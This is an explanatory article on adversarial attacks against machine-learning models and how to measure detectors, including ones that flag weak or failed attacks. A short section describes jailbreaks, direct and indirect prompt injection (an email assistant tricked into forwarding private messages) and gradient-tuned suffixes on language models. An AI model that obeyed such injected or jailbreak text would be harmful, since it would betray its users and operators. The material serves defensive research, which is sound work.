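# Detecting weak and failed adversarial attacks on AI models

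## What adversarial attacks are and where a defender can look for them

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model err by altering or composing its input. The classic target is an image classifier, a model that takes a picture and returns a label, usually with a score for each possible label. The attacker adds a pattern that is too faint for a person to notice but makes the classifier return the wrong label. Researchers have since built similar attacks on speech recognisers, malware detectors and chatbots. All of these attacks act on a model that has already been trained. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem called poisoning.

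The standard example of an adversarial attack comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They added a pattern to a photograph of a panda, computed to mislead the image classifier GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). The pattern is an adversarial perturbation, a change to an input chosen to make a model err. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that even when magnified, the pattern has no structure a human observer can recognise.

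Perturbation strength, written ε, is the largest change the attacker allows. For images, this usually means that no pixel value in the altered copy $x'$ may differ from its counterpart in the original $x$ by more than ε. The panda attack used ε = 0.007, about one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Interpreting ε requires knowing the pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues also used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and people could still read the digits because the images are almost pure black and white. Raising ε makes an error more likely, but it also makes the change easier for a person to spot, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes.

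### How a gradient attack builds a perturbation

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. In a gradient attack, the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss.

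The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only that direction. It computes the gradient once, then moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $y$ the correct label. Such small changes are enough because there are many of them and their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$. For 150,000 pixel values, weights of average size 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the shift is 10.5, although each pixel value contributes only 0.00007 on average. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, so it is a poor substitute for a weak attack when testing a detector.

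One big step is crude, since the gradient changes as the picture changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied a multi-step version, projected gradient descent or PGD. It typically runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
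3. Pull any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value back to the limit.
4. Repeat with a fresh gradient.

When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD, the loss climbed quickly and levelled off after a few steps. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

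The procedure always produces a perturbation, but the perturbation may not change the model's prediction, as *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) states.

### What the attacker knows, and transfer between models

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most send inputs and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between these two, but papers differ on what the term includes, so its meaning needs checking in each paper.

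A black-box attacker has two main options. The first is trial and error, making small changes to the image and observing how the model's scores or label change. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The second is transfer, where the attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute model with known weights, then uses it on the real target, hoping it works there too.

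Attacks made for one model often fail on another. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with an adversarially trained one, whose training data included attacked images with their correct labels. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images made for it, but only 40.9% of those made for the adversarially trained network, so about six in ten of the transferred attacks failed. These transferred attacks are examples of mismatched perturbations, which are used on an input or model other than the one they were made for. Mądry and colleagues saw the same tendency on small colour photographs. Their most robust network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

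### The corresponding attacks on language models

To attack a language model, an attacker writes or edits text. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, for instance by asking it to role-play a character without rules or by encoding a forbidden request in a cipher. A prompt injection works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In a direct injection, the user types text meant to override the application developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the model will later read. Vassilev and colleagues describe, for example, how an assistant built into an email program might then forward private messages to the attacker.

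Some jailbreaks also use gradients. An optimiser tunes a string of characters, appended to the prompt, until the model begins its reply with something like "Sure", and strings tuned on open models can transfer to closed ones. But text has no natural ε, the bound on how far an attack may change an input, because very different strings can have the same meaning. For example, an attacker can draw a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

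### A weak attack can succeed and a strong one can fail

From here on, an attack attempt is any input that someone has deliberately written or altered to make the model err, whether or not it works. A weak attack is an attempt with low perturbation strength. A failed attack is an attempt, of any strength, after which the model still does what it should.

A perturbation changes the label only if it moves the model's scores far enough to close the margin, which is the gap between the score for the chosen class and the score for the runner-up. A tiny change can therefore be enough for one image, while a much larger one fails on another image or a more robust model.

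| | Model errs (attack succeeds) | Model stays correct (attack fails) |
|---|---|---|
| **Low strength (weak attack)** | The panda picture: ε = 0.007, and GoogLeNet answers "gibbon" | A hypothetical case: the same ε on a picture with a wide margin narrows the gap, but the label holds |
| **High strength** | Digits at ε = 0.25: an ordinary network gets 89.4% of them wrong | Digits at ε = 0.25: an adversarially trained network gets only 17.9% wrong, so about 82% of attempts fail |

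In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label. If the attacker aims for "gibbon" and the model answers "sloth", the attacker has missed the goal, but the attack is still successful by the definition above because the model has erred. For language models, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies with experiments on 11 models, that a low attack success rate can mean that the model could not carry out a disguised request, rather than that it recognised and refused it.

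Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether failed attempts count. The NIST glossary includes only modified inputs that cause misclassification or misbehaviour. An older definition, adopted in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, depends on the attacker's intention and so includes failures. The choice affects published results. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a survey with its own comparison of eight detectors, defines the detection rate as the share of *successful* adversarial examples that a detector catches, which excludes failed ones. Whether a defender should care about failed attempts is disputed, and a detection rate that excludes them provides no evidence either way.

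### Four places to look

An **output-based detector** uses only what the model returns, such as labels, scores or text. A simple one flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this score for catching ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs, but warned that the probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence. In the panda example, any threshold high enough to flag the attacked photograph, at 99.3%, would also flag the clean one, at 57.7%.

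When an attack on an image classifier fails, the image gets the same label as the clean version would, so a detector that uses only labels cannot detect the attack. The classifier's scores can still reveal it if the perturbation narrowed the gap between the two highest scores. With a language model, a refusal is a correct response to a jailbreak and also some evidence of one, although models refuse harmless requests too.

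An input-based detector examines the picture or prompt for traces of manipulation. *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (2021) compares part of the task to steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. Its image-reading network avoids average pooling in the early layers, because averaging neighbouring pixels would smooth away the noise it has to find. The perturbation is in the pixels whether or not it fools the classifier, so this kind of signal can be present even when the classifier's output is correct. Printing or compressing the image may weaken both the signal and the attack.

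A defender can look for attacks in the model's internal activity, the intermediate values it computes on the way to its answer. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), a small extra network branches off one layer of the classifier and returns the probability that the input is adversarial. To build this detector, the defender trains the classifier as usual, makes an attacked copy of every training image, freezes the classifier, and trains the branch to tell originals from copies. An attack that doesn't change the final label may still change the intermediate values, but a branch trained on one attack method at one strength may not respond to a fainter change.

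A query-history detector, which papers call stateful, compares each query with earlier ones. For example, a black-box attacker might send several hundred slightly different copies of one photograph to find out where the label flips. Each copy may look harmless and many will get the right label, but the run of near-duplicates is unusual. Failed attempts help reveal the attack because they are part of this pattern. This method is weak against an attacker who prepares everything on a substitute model and sends the target a single picture. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues recommend monitoring and logging user activity to find both attempted and successful direct injections.

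The input, the model's internal activity and the query history can all show signs of an attack even when the output is correct. Output scores sometimes show them too, but a label without scores cannot. These categories overlap somewhat, since some detectors alter the input slightly and check whether the prediction changes.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the detector flags an input. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

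The area under that curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four harmless inputs score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.45, the detector flags two of the three attacks and one of the four harmless inputs, so its true positive rate is 67% and its false positive rate is 25%. The AUROC is the share of all pairs of one attack and one harmless input in which the attack scores higher. Here that is ten of twelve pairs, or 0.83. Now suppose the attack that scored 0.3 failed, and the evaluator follows the common convention of leaving out failed attacks. The attack scores higher in all eight remaining pairs, so the same detector has an AUROC of 1.

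## Decide whether failed attacks must be detected

Anyone who builds a detector has to decide whether it should flag attacks that leave the model's answer correct. This decision determines which inputs count as attacks in the training and test data, and it can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Several research groups have argued that detectors don't need to flag these attacks. Researchers who look at the whole system around the model, including its logs and user accounts, have reasons to disagree.

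### The case for letting failures pass

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) write in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* that unsuccessful adversarial examples "do not have to be detected". An attacked image that keeps its correct label does no harm, because the system acts on the same answer it would have given without the attack. Rejecting the image would deny a correct answer to a user who innocently uploaded a picture that someone else had tampered with. A detector tuned to detect fainter traces will usually also raise more false alarms on harmless inputs.

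Their own detector suits this position. One network classifies the image, and a second network redraws it from the first network's internal description of the class it chose. The detector flags the input if the drawing differs too much from it. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a "3" as an "8". The second network then draws something like an 8, and the detector flags the mismatch. If the attack fails, the second network draws a 3, which differs little from the input, so a detector of this design will probably miss most failed attacks.

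A true positive rate over all attempts would penalise the detector for those misses. Qin and colleagues therefore proposed the undetected rate, the share of all attempts that both succeed and escape detection. For $N$ attempts it is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i) \neq y_i \ \text{and}\ d(x'_i) \leq \theta\big]$$

$f(x'_i)$ is the label the model gives to the attacked input, $y_i$ is the correct label, $d$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\theta$ is the threshold. The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Qin and colleagues set $\theta$ so that the detector flagged 5% of clean validation images. In one test on handwritten digits, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that fools the model, fooled all three of their networks every time, but the undetected rate ranged from 19% to 63%.

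Malinin and Gales had defined much the same quantity a year earlier, in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, and called it the joint success rate. They argue that in a real deployment an attack succeeds only if it changes the prediction and also evades detection. The joint success rate therefore reflects how well a system resists attacks as well as how well it detects them, while an ordinary ROC curve reflects only detection. Malinin and Gales report the rate at the threshold where it equals the share of clean inputs wrongly rejected, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Qin and colleagues.

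Malinin and Gales also point out that a system's designer does not know which wrong label an attacker wanted. For targeted attacks, the undetected rate in Qin and colleagues' work counts only errors that produce the attacker's chosen label, so it leaves out other errors and can understate the danger.

The idea of a joint criterion appeared earlier. *SafetyNet* (2017) describes an attacker who searches for an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector misses. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (2020) scores detectors by how often attacks still succeed when the detector is in use. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its detector cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method from 60.8% to 18.0%.

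A joint measure is especially useful against an attacker who knows about the detector. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that such an attacker has to give up some success to avoid detection. If fooling the model and escaping detection were measured separately, an attack that always did one but never the other would look strong on one measure, even though it did no damage.

### Failures often come before a success

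The undetected rate treats each attempt as a separate event. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) objects that attacks on deployed models usually follow a series of earlier queries. A black-box attacker learns about the model by sending inputs, many of which fail. In the paper's simulation, one black-box attack on an ordinary image classifier averaged about 63 queries before it worked.

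Eykholt and colleagues compare failed attacks to wrong passwords on a login page. One wrong password does no harm, but the login system still counts it. When the count reaches a limit, the system locks the account for a while and raises an alert, because repeated failures suggest that someone is guessing. Research on adversarial attacks typically lets the attacker guess without limit. They propose a query-history detector as the equivalent of the login limit. It does not need to determine whether any particular input would fool the model.

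One of their real cases shows what happens without such a limit. In 2018, two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to get past a facial recognition system that protected the tax system. They bypassed the phone's camera and fed images directly to the model. The app apparently allowed unlimited tries without penalty.

The login comparison is imperfect because a login system can identify failed attempts by checking the password, whereas a classifier that correctly labels an attacked panda "panda" has no such check. The defender must first recognise that there was an attack. Some harmless behaviour also resembles probing, such as uploading several nearly identical photographs from one burst. These false alarms matter less if the defender waits for several alarms before blocking anyone, just as a login page tolerates a few typing errors.

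A more serious objection is that an attacker may fail where the defender cannot see it. Eykholt and colleagues describe how a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, exposed source code and credentials. With these, an attacker could have downloaded information about the model and practised on a private copy. In another case, security researchers sent many emails through the filtering company Proofpoint, which attached its model's scores to the email headers. They used the scores to train an imitation of the model, then designed their attack using the imitation. The emails they sent only to collect scores were not failed attacks, because they were not meant to make the model err.

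Looking for failures therefore helps most when the attacker has to learn by querying the defender's own service.

### An attack that fails on one model may work on another

In *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) trained 1,025 image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They attacked one model using 9,195 small photographs that it had labelled correctly, then ran the altered photographs through the other 1,024.

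| Attack | Fooled the attacked model | Fooled the other models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| Basic iterative method, a multi-step version | 99.4% | 58.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, with settings that favour transfer | 99.9% | 94.1% |

Suppose a defender runs one of the other models. With the fast gradient sign method, 61.7% of the altered pictures fail on that model on average, but only 21.1% fail on the model they were made for. So at least 40.6% of all the pictures fail on the defender's model but work on the model they were made for, which is about two-thirds of the failures the defender sees. If the defender could recognise these pictures, they would be worth reporting to whoever runs the model they work on.

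These perturbations worked on the models they were made for, so the figures do not measure how often an attack that fails on its intended model will work on another. That rate may be much lower. All the models also shared one architecture, which probably made transfer easier.

A failed attack may also work on the same model after some adjustment. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) notes that researchers have tested defences with badly configured attacks, such as attacks with too few steps. Some defences also hide the gradient the attack needs, so the attack fails even though the model is still vulnerable. More careful attacks later showed that such defences were much weaker than they had seemed.

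If a model has withstood strong attacks designed specifically for it, a defender can reasonably argue that the model needs no alarm for attacks it resists, because an alarm would mainly add work. But if the defender knows only that one attempt failed, the model may be robust or the attacker may have been careless, and a careless attacker can try again with better settings.

### What a failed attack can reveal about the attacker

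A detected failure gives the defender a sample, which can show what decision the attacker wants to influence, which account sent the input and how the attacker altered it. Eykholt and colleagues cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who looked for adversarial examples among the inputs to a deployed phishing-page detector and found a small number. None used the published attack methods. The attackers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. A defender with such samples can write rules for the methods attackers actually use.

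Pixel-level attacks may reveal less. When a targeted attack fails, the model returns the correct label, so the output doesn't show which label the attacker wanted, although the label with the second-highest score may be a clue. Different methods seem to leave different traces, since detectors trained on one attack performed best against the same attack, as Steinberg and Munro expected. But those detectors only separated attacked images from clean ones and did not identify the method. Even correctly identifying the method would reveal little about who was responsible, because anyone can download the standard attack libraries.

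Successful attacks also leave samples, but a defender who detects a failed attack gets the information before any harm occurs. This is an advantage only if someone has time to examine the sample.

### Counting only successes hides how often a system is attacked

*Extending XReason* (2025) tested a classifier that separates normal network traffic from malicious traffic. Its perturbations fooled the classifier on 2,821 of 8,853 samples, so a record of only the successes would include fewer than a third of the attempts. Such a record shrinks as a model becomes more robust, so attackers could seem to have lost interest even if they are trying as hard as ever.

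The obvious objection is that alarms are not attacks either. If attacks are rare, most alarms may be false. A defender can correct for this roughly. Let $q$ be the share of all inputs that the detector flags, $t$ its true positive rate over all attempts and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of inputs that are attacks is then

$$a = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

If the detector flags 3% of traffic, and tests show that it flags 81% of attacks and 1% of harmless inputs, the estimated share of attacks in traffic is (3% − 1%) / (81% − 1%), or 2.5%. The least reliable input is $t$, the share of attacks flagged, because it comes from test attacks that may not resemble the real ones. The method is safer for spotting a rise or fall in attacks than for measuring their exact number.

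### How evaluations treat failed attacks

Many published detection rates exclude failed attacks. The survey by Aldahdooh and colleagues, for example, counts only successful ones. In one of its tests on handwritten digits, the classifier still labelled 77% of the attacked images correctly. The reported detection rates, which range from 59% to 100% across eight detectors, therefore cover at most the remaining 23% of images.

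*Extending XReason* also calculates its detection rate from successful attacks only, leaving out the 6,032 that failed. It reports a rate of 61.4%, as its detector caught 1,731 of the 2,821 successful attacks. The detector missed the other 1,090, which is an undetected rate of 12.3% across all 8,853 attempts.

Dropping failures can also distort comparisons. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) attack each image in several ways and count the image as detected only if the detector catches every version that fools the classifier. They discard the other versions. This combined test should be harder than testing one attack at a time, yet some detectors scored better on it. Granese and colleagues explain that the two kinds of test cover different sets of images. For example, if one version of an image fails and the detector catches the three that succeed, the image counts as a correct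 detection in the combined test but is left out of the separate test of the failed attack.

Steinberg and Munro kept every altered image and labelled it an attack, whether or not it had fooled the model. They expected this to matter little for the two stronger attacks, which almost always worked. About a fifth of the fast gradient sign method attacks in their data had failed, and they say the effect of including these needs further study.

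Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, report results both ways for a detector called SFAD. One attack on handwritten digits was so weak that the classifier still got 96.3% of the images right. Its results support three very different scores:

- 99.96% if an attempt counts as handled when SFAD flags it or the classifier labels it correctly
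- 98.9% if only successful attacks count
- about 23% if SFAD has to flag every attempt

Their figures also imply that SFAD flagged only about 20% of the failed attempts, which the 99.96% figure alone does not show. It flagged about 10% of clean images, so it was only about twice as likely to flag a failed attack as a clean image.

The term "adversarial example" does not show whether a paper requires failed attacks to be detected. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, calculates attack success as successful adversarial examples divided by all adversarial examples, so it counts failed attacks as adversarial examples. Qin and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that fools the classifier, but then discuss "unsuccessful" ones. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which concerns models that take both images and text,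 treats detection as deciding whether an image "has been adversarially perturbed", which, taken literally, includes every failed perturbation.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends that evaluations attack each detector directly, check the perturbation limits, and report how often the attacks succeed. If an evaluation omits the success rate, readers can credit the detector for results that are due to weak attacks.

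### Two detectors that trade places

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 attacks, and 200 succeed. Two detectors, A and B, have the same false positive rate on harmless inputs.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks flagged, of 200 | 180 | 150 |
| Failed attacks flagged, of 800 | 80 | 720 |
| True positive rate, successes only | 90% | 75% |
| True positive rate, all attempts | 26% | 87% |
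| Undetected rate | 2% | 5% |

A is better by the undetected rate, and B is far better by the true positive rate over all attempts. The formulas show why. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $d_s$ the share of successes that the detector flags and $d_f$ the share of failures that it flags. Then

$$\text{undetected rate} = s(1 - d_s)$$

$$\text{true positive rate over all attempts} = s\,d_s + (1 - s)\,d_f$$

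The undetected rate does not depend on $d_f$, so a detector can miss every failed attack without changing this rate. When few attacks succeed, the true positive rate depends mostly on $d_f$, so it can be high even if the detector misses many of the attacks that do harm.

The undetected rate also depends on the model. Suppose the operator improves the model so that only 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, while each detector still flags the same shares of successes and failures. B's undetected rate falls from 5% to 1.25%. A's alarms drop from 260 to 140, which could look like fewer attacks, while B's rise slightly, from 870 to about 890.

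Which detector gives better protection depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose that each attempt has the same chances as in the table, independently of earlier ones, and that an alarm always blocks the flagged input. If the attacker can simply try again, the chance of at least one undetected success in 50 attempts is 64% with A and 92% with B. If the first alarm also ends the attacker's access, the chance of ever getting an undetected success is

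$$\frac{\text{undetected rate}}{\text{undetected rate} + \text{true positive rate over all attempts}}$$

This is 7.1% for A and 5.4% for B. B now does slightly better because it usually catches the attacker during a failed attempt. Closing an account after one alarm would be too harsh in practice because some alarms are false, and an attacker may be able to open another account. But the calculation shows that detecting failed attacks can prevent successful ones if an alarm affects what the attacker can do next.

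### Which measure suits which purpose

| Purpose | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop individual wrong answers | Undetected rate | Attack success rate without the detector |
| Compare detectors that protect different models | True positive rate on successes | How many attacks succeeded on each model |
| Find attackers before they succeed | True positive rate on failures | Whether an alarm can limit further attempts |
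| Follow the number of attacks over time | True positive rates on successes and failures, separately | Which attacks the test included |

All of these measures need a stated false positive rate, because a detector that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100% and an undetected rate of zero. If the attacker knows about the detector, the evaluator should also test attacks designed to evade it.

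The undetected rate is a reasonable measure for a classifier that runs offline on a device the attacker has, since nobody would receive an alarm about a failed attack. An online service with logs and user accounts should also measure how many failed attacks it detects. An evaluator who doesn't know how others will use a detector can publish four counts: successful attacks flagged, successful attacks missed, failed attacks flagged and failed attacks missed. Together with the false positive rate, these let readers calculate every measure in the table.

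## Measure what output-based detectors miss when perturbations are weak

An output-based detector can respond to an attack only to the extent that the attack changes the model's output. A weak perturbation may barely change the output, so a detection rate measured on strong attacks is a poor predictor of the rate on weak ones. An evaluator needs to know what the detector computes and how much a perturbation of a given strength can change the result.

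### From class scores to suspicion scores

A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Most output-based detectors reduce these numbers to one of four quantities.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class confidence | The largest $p_k$ | Low |
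| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | High |
| Margin | Highest raw score minus the second highest | Small |
| Feature-squeezing score | Difference between the probabilities for the input and for a simplified copy | Large |

With only two classes, confidence, entropy and margin carry the same information, because the margin determines the other two. With more classes, they can disagree. Suppose one picture gets 50% for each of two classes, and another gets 50% for one class and 10% for each of five others. Both have a top-class confidence of 50%. The margin is zero for the first picture and 1.6 for the second, so a margin detector ranks the first as more suspicious. An entropy detector ranks the second as more suspicious, because its entropy is 1.50, compared with 0.69 for the first.

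Feature squeezing needs at least one extra run of the model:

1. Run the picture through the classifier and record the probabilities.
2. Make a simplified copy, either by reducing the number of brightness levels (quantising) or by blending each pixel with its neighbours (smoothing).
3. Run the copy through the same classifier.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The total lies between 0 and 2.

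Squeezing is meant to remove a faint perturbation but leave the object recognisable, so that the prediction moves back towards the correct label. If squeezing works perfectly and the copy gets exactly the probabilities of the clean original, the score equals the amount by which the attack changed the probabilities. An attack that hardly changed them therefore gets a score close to zero. A variant that compares only labels gives exactly zero for every attack that left the label unchanged. The score is also low when squeezing fails to remove the perturbation, because the picture and its copy then get the same altered prediction.

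### A linear example

A hypothetical two-class model classifies colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, each with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, then adds up the results and a constant to get the margin in favour of the correct label. One clean picture has a margin of 2.

A fully aligned perturbation moves every pixel value in the direction that lowers this margin. At strength ε it lowers the margin by

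$$3{,}072 \times 0.05 \times \varepsilon = 153.6\,\varepsilon$$

That is 4.82 at ε = 8/255 and 0.60 at ε = 1/255. Only the stronger perturbation flips the label. The last column of the table gives values for the case where squeezing restores the clean picture perfectly.

| ε | Margin for the correct label | Label | Top-class confidence | Entropy | Squeezing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | Correct | 88% | 0.37 | 0 |
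| 1/255 | 1.40 | Correct | 80% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 2/255 | 0.80 | Correct | 69% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3/255 | 0.19 | Correct | 55% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | −0.41 | Wrong | 60% | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 8/255 | −2.82 | Wrong | 94% | 0.22 | 1.65 |

The label stays the same up to ε = 3/255, but the scores change at well below that value. The failed attack at 3/255 has the lowest confidence and the highest entropy in the table, so a detector using either quantity would flag it first. A detector that uses scores can therefore sometimes detect a failed attack.

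The successful attack at 8/255 instead makes the model more confident in its wrong answer than it was in the right one, as with the panda picture, so looking for low confidence does not help detect it. Only the squeezing score rises with every row of the table.

At ε = 1/255 every score has moved a little, but this may not help the detector, because it does not have the clean original for comparison and many harmless pictures also have a confidence of 80%. Squeezing removes real detail from harmless pictures too, so a score of 0.16 may be ordinary.

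Random noise that moves each pixel value up or down by 8/255 typically changes the margin by about 0.09, roughly 1/55 of the aligned perturbation's effect.

### The limit on any output-based detector

How well any detector can do depends on how much the outputs for attacked inputs differ, as a group, from the outputs for harmless ones. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of outputs for harmless inputs and $Q$ the distribution for attacked inputs. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of outputs $A$:

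$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A \, |Q(A) - P(A)|$$

A detector flags some set of outputs. Its true positive rate is the probability of that set under $Q$, and its false positive rate is the probability under $P$. The difference can't exceed the largest gap over all sets, so

$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} \leq \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the distance is 0.04 and the operator tolerates a 1% false positive rate, no detector of this kind can flag more than 5% of the attacks, however much training data it has. If the attack leaves the outputs unchanged, the distance is zero and the detector flags attacked and harmless inputs equally often.

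"Outputs" here means everything the detector reads, which for feature squeezing includes the model's probabilities for the simplified copy of the input. Reading more outputs can raise the limit but never lower it, so the worst case for the detector is a model that returns only a label.

Suppose that suspicion scores for harmless inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that an attack shifts the distribution upwards without changing its shape.

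| Shift | Total variation distance | AUROC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 53% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 76% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 92% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 98% | 75% |

With a shift of 0.1, the detector flags attacks barely more often than harmless inputs. The middle rows matter for reading published results because they show that a detector with an AUROC of 92% can still miss almost two-thirds of attacks at a strict threshold.

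Measurements can only put a lower bound on the distance, which is at least the difference between the two rates that a detector achieves. A low detection rate doesn't show that the distance is small, because the outputs may have hardly changed or the detector may make poor use of them.

### What happens as the strength rises

Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) tested detection at several perturbation strengths in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*. One of their tasks was semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture with a category such as road, car or pedestrian.

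One detection method builds a consistency check into the model's outputs. The network assigns each class a codeword made of bits and predicts each bit separately, whereas an ordinary network has one output per class. With four classes, the codewords are 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001, and any two of them differ in exactly two places. Suppose the network predicts 1110 for a pixel. This matches no class, but it differs from each of the first three codewords by one bit. The decoder finds the closest valid set of class probabilities, here one-third for each of those three classes, and measures the error that remains.

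Uncertain pixels produce errors even in clean pictures, so a small extra network learns from those pictures how much error is normal at each level of confidence and entropy. The suspicion score is the share of pixels whose error exceeds the 85th percentile for comparable clean pixels. The operator needs no attacked pictures to train this detector, but has to train the segmentation model with the new outputs.

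In this work, ε is the root-mean-square change across all pixel values, presumably in brightness steps out of 255. For the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by the same amount, ε equals the usual per-pixel limit. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixel values fully dark or fully bright, so single values can change by far more than ε. The table gives AUROC in percent on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

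| Perturbation | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 96.4 |
| PGD | 90.6 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| Attack on car pixels only | 61.3 | 69.6 | 80.1 | 87.7 | 91.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 74.8 | 91.4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 50.2 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 70.7 | 89.1 |

The two kinds of noise stand in for natural disturbances. At ε ≤ 2, the detector's AUROC on them is between 50% and 55%, close to chance, and they hardly affect segmentation quality. This fits the linear example, in which random changes mostly cancel out. The result shows that the detector responds to changes in the model's behaviour and can miss a change in the image that does not affect that behaviour. Missing this noise is not a fault, since the noise is neither hostile nor harmful, but the detector would probably also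 miss a failed attack with equally little effect on the outputs. Görnhardt and colleagues did not test failed attacks as a separate group.

The attack on car pixels is designed to change their labels without changing the rest of the segmentation. Even when this attack did the most damage, the model kept 70.1% of its clean segmentation quality, compared with 2.7% under PGD. This smaller effect makes the attack harder to detect at low strength. For a self-driving vehicle, an attack that removes only the cars from the segmentation could be just as dangerous as one that corrupts the whole scene.

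Stronger attacks are sometimes harder to detect. For PGD, detection peaks at ε = 4 and then falls. An attack that makes objects vanish from an object-detection model's output showed the same pattern. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that at higher strengths the model becomes more confident in its background predictions, much as the linear model became confident in its wrong label.

Weak attacks were much harder to detect on BDD100K, another driving dataset. At ε = 1, AUROC was 65.1% for the fast gradient sign method and 57.7% for PGD. The detector may explain part of the gap to Cityscapes, since these figures use the average error as the score, without the correction for confidence. Detection was also much poorer on ADE20K, which has 150 classes, compared with 19 in the two driving datasets. Predictions for its clean images vary more, so an attack has to change the outputs more to stand out.

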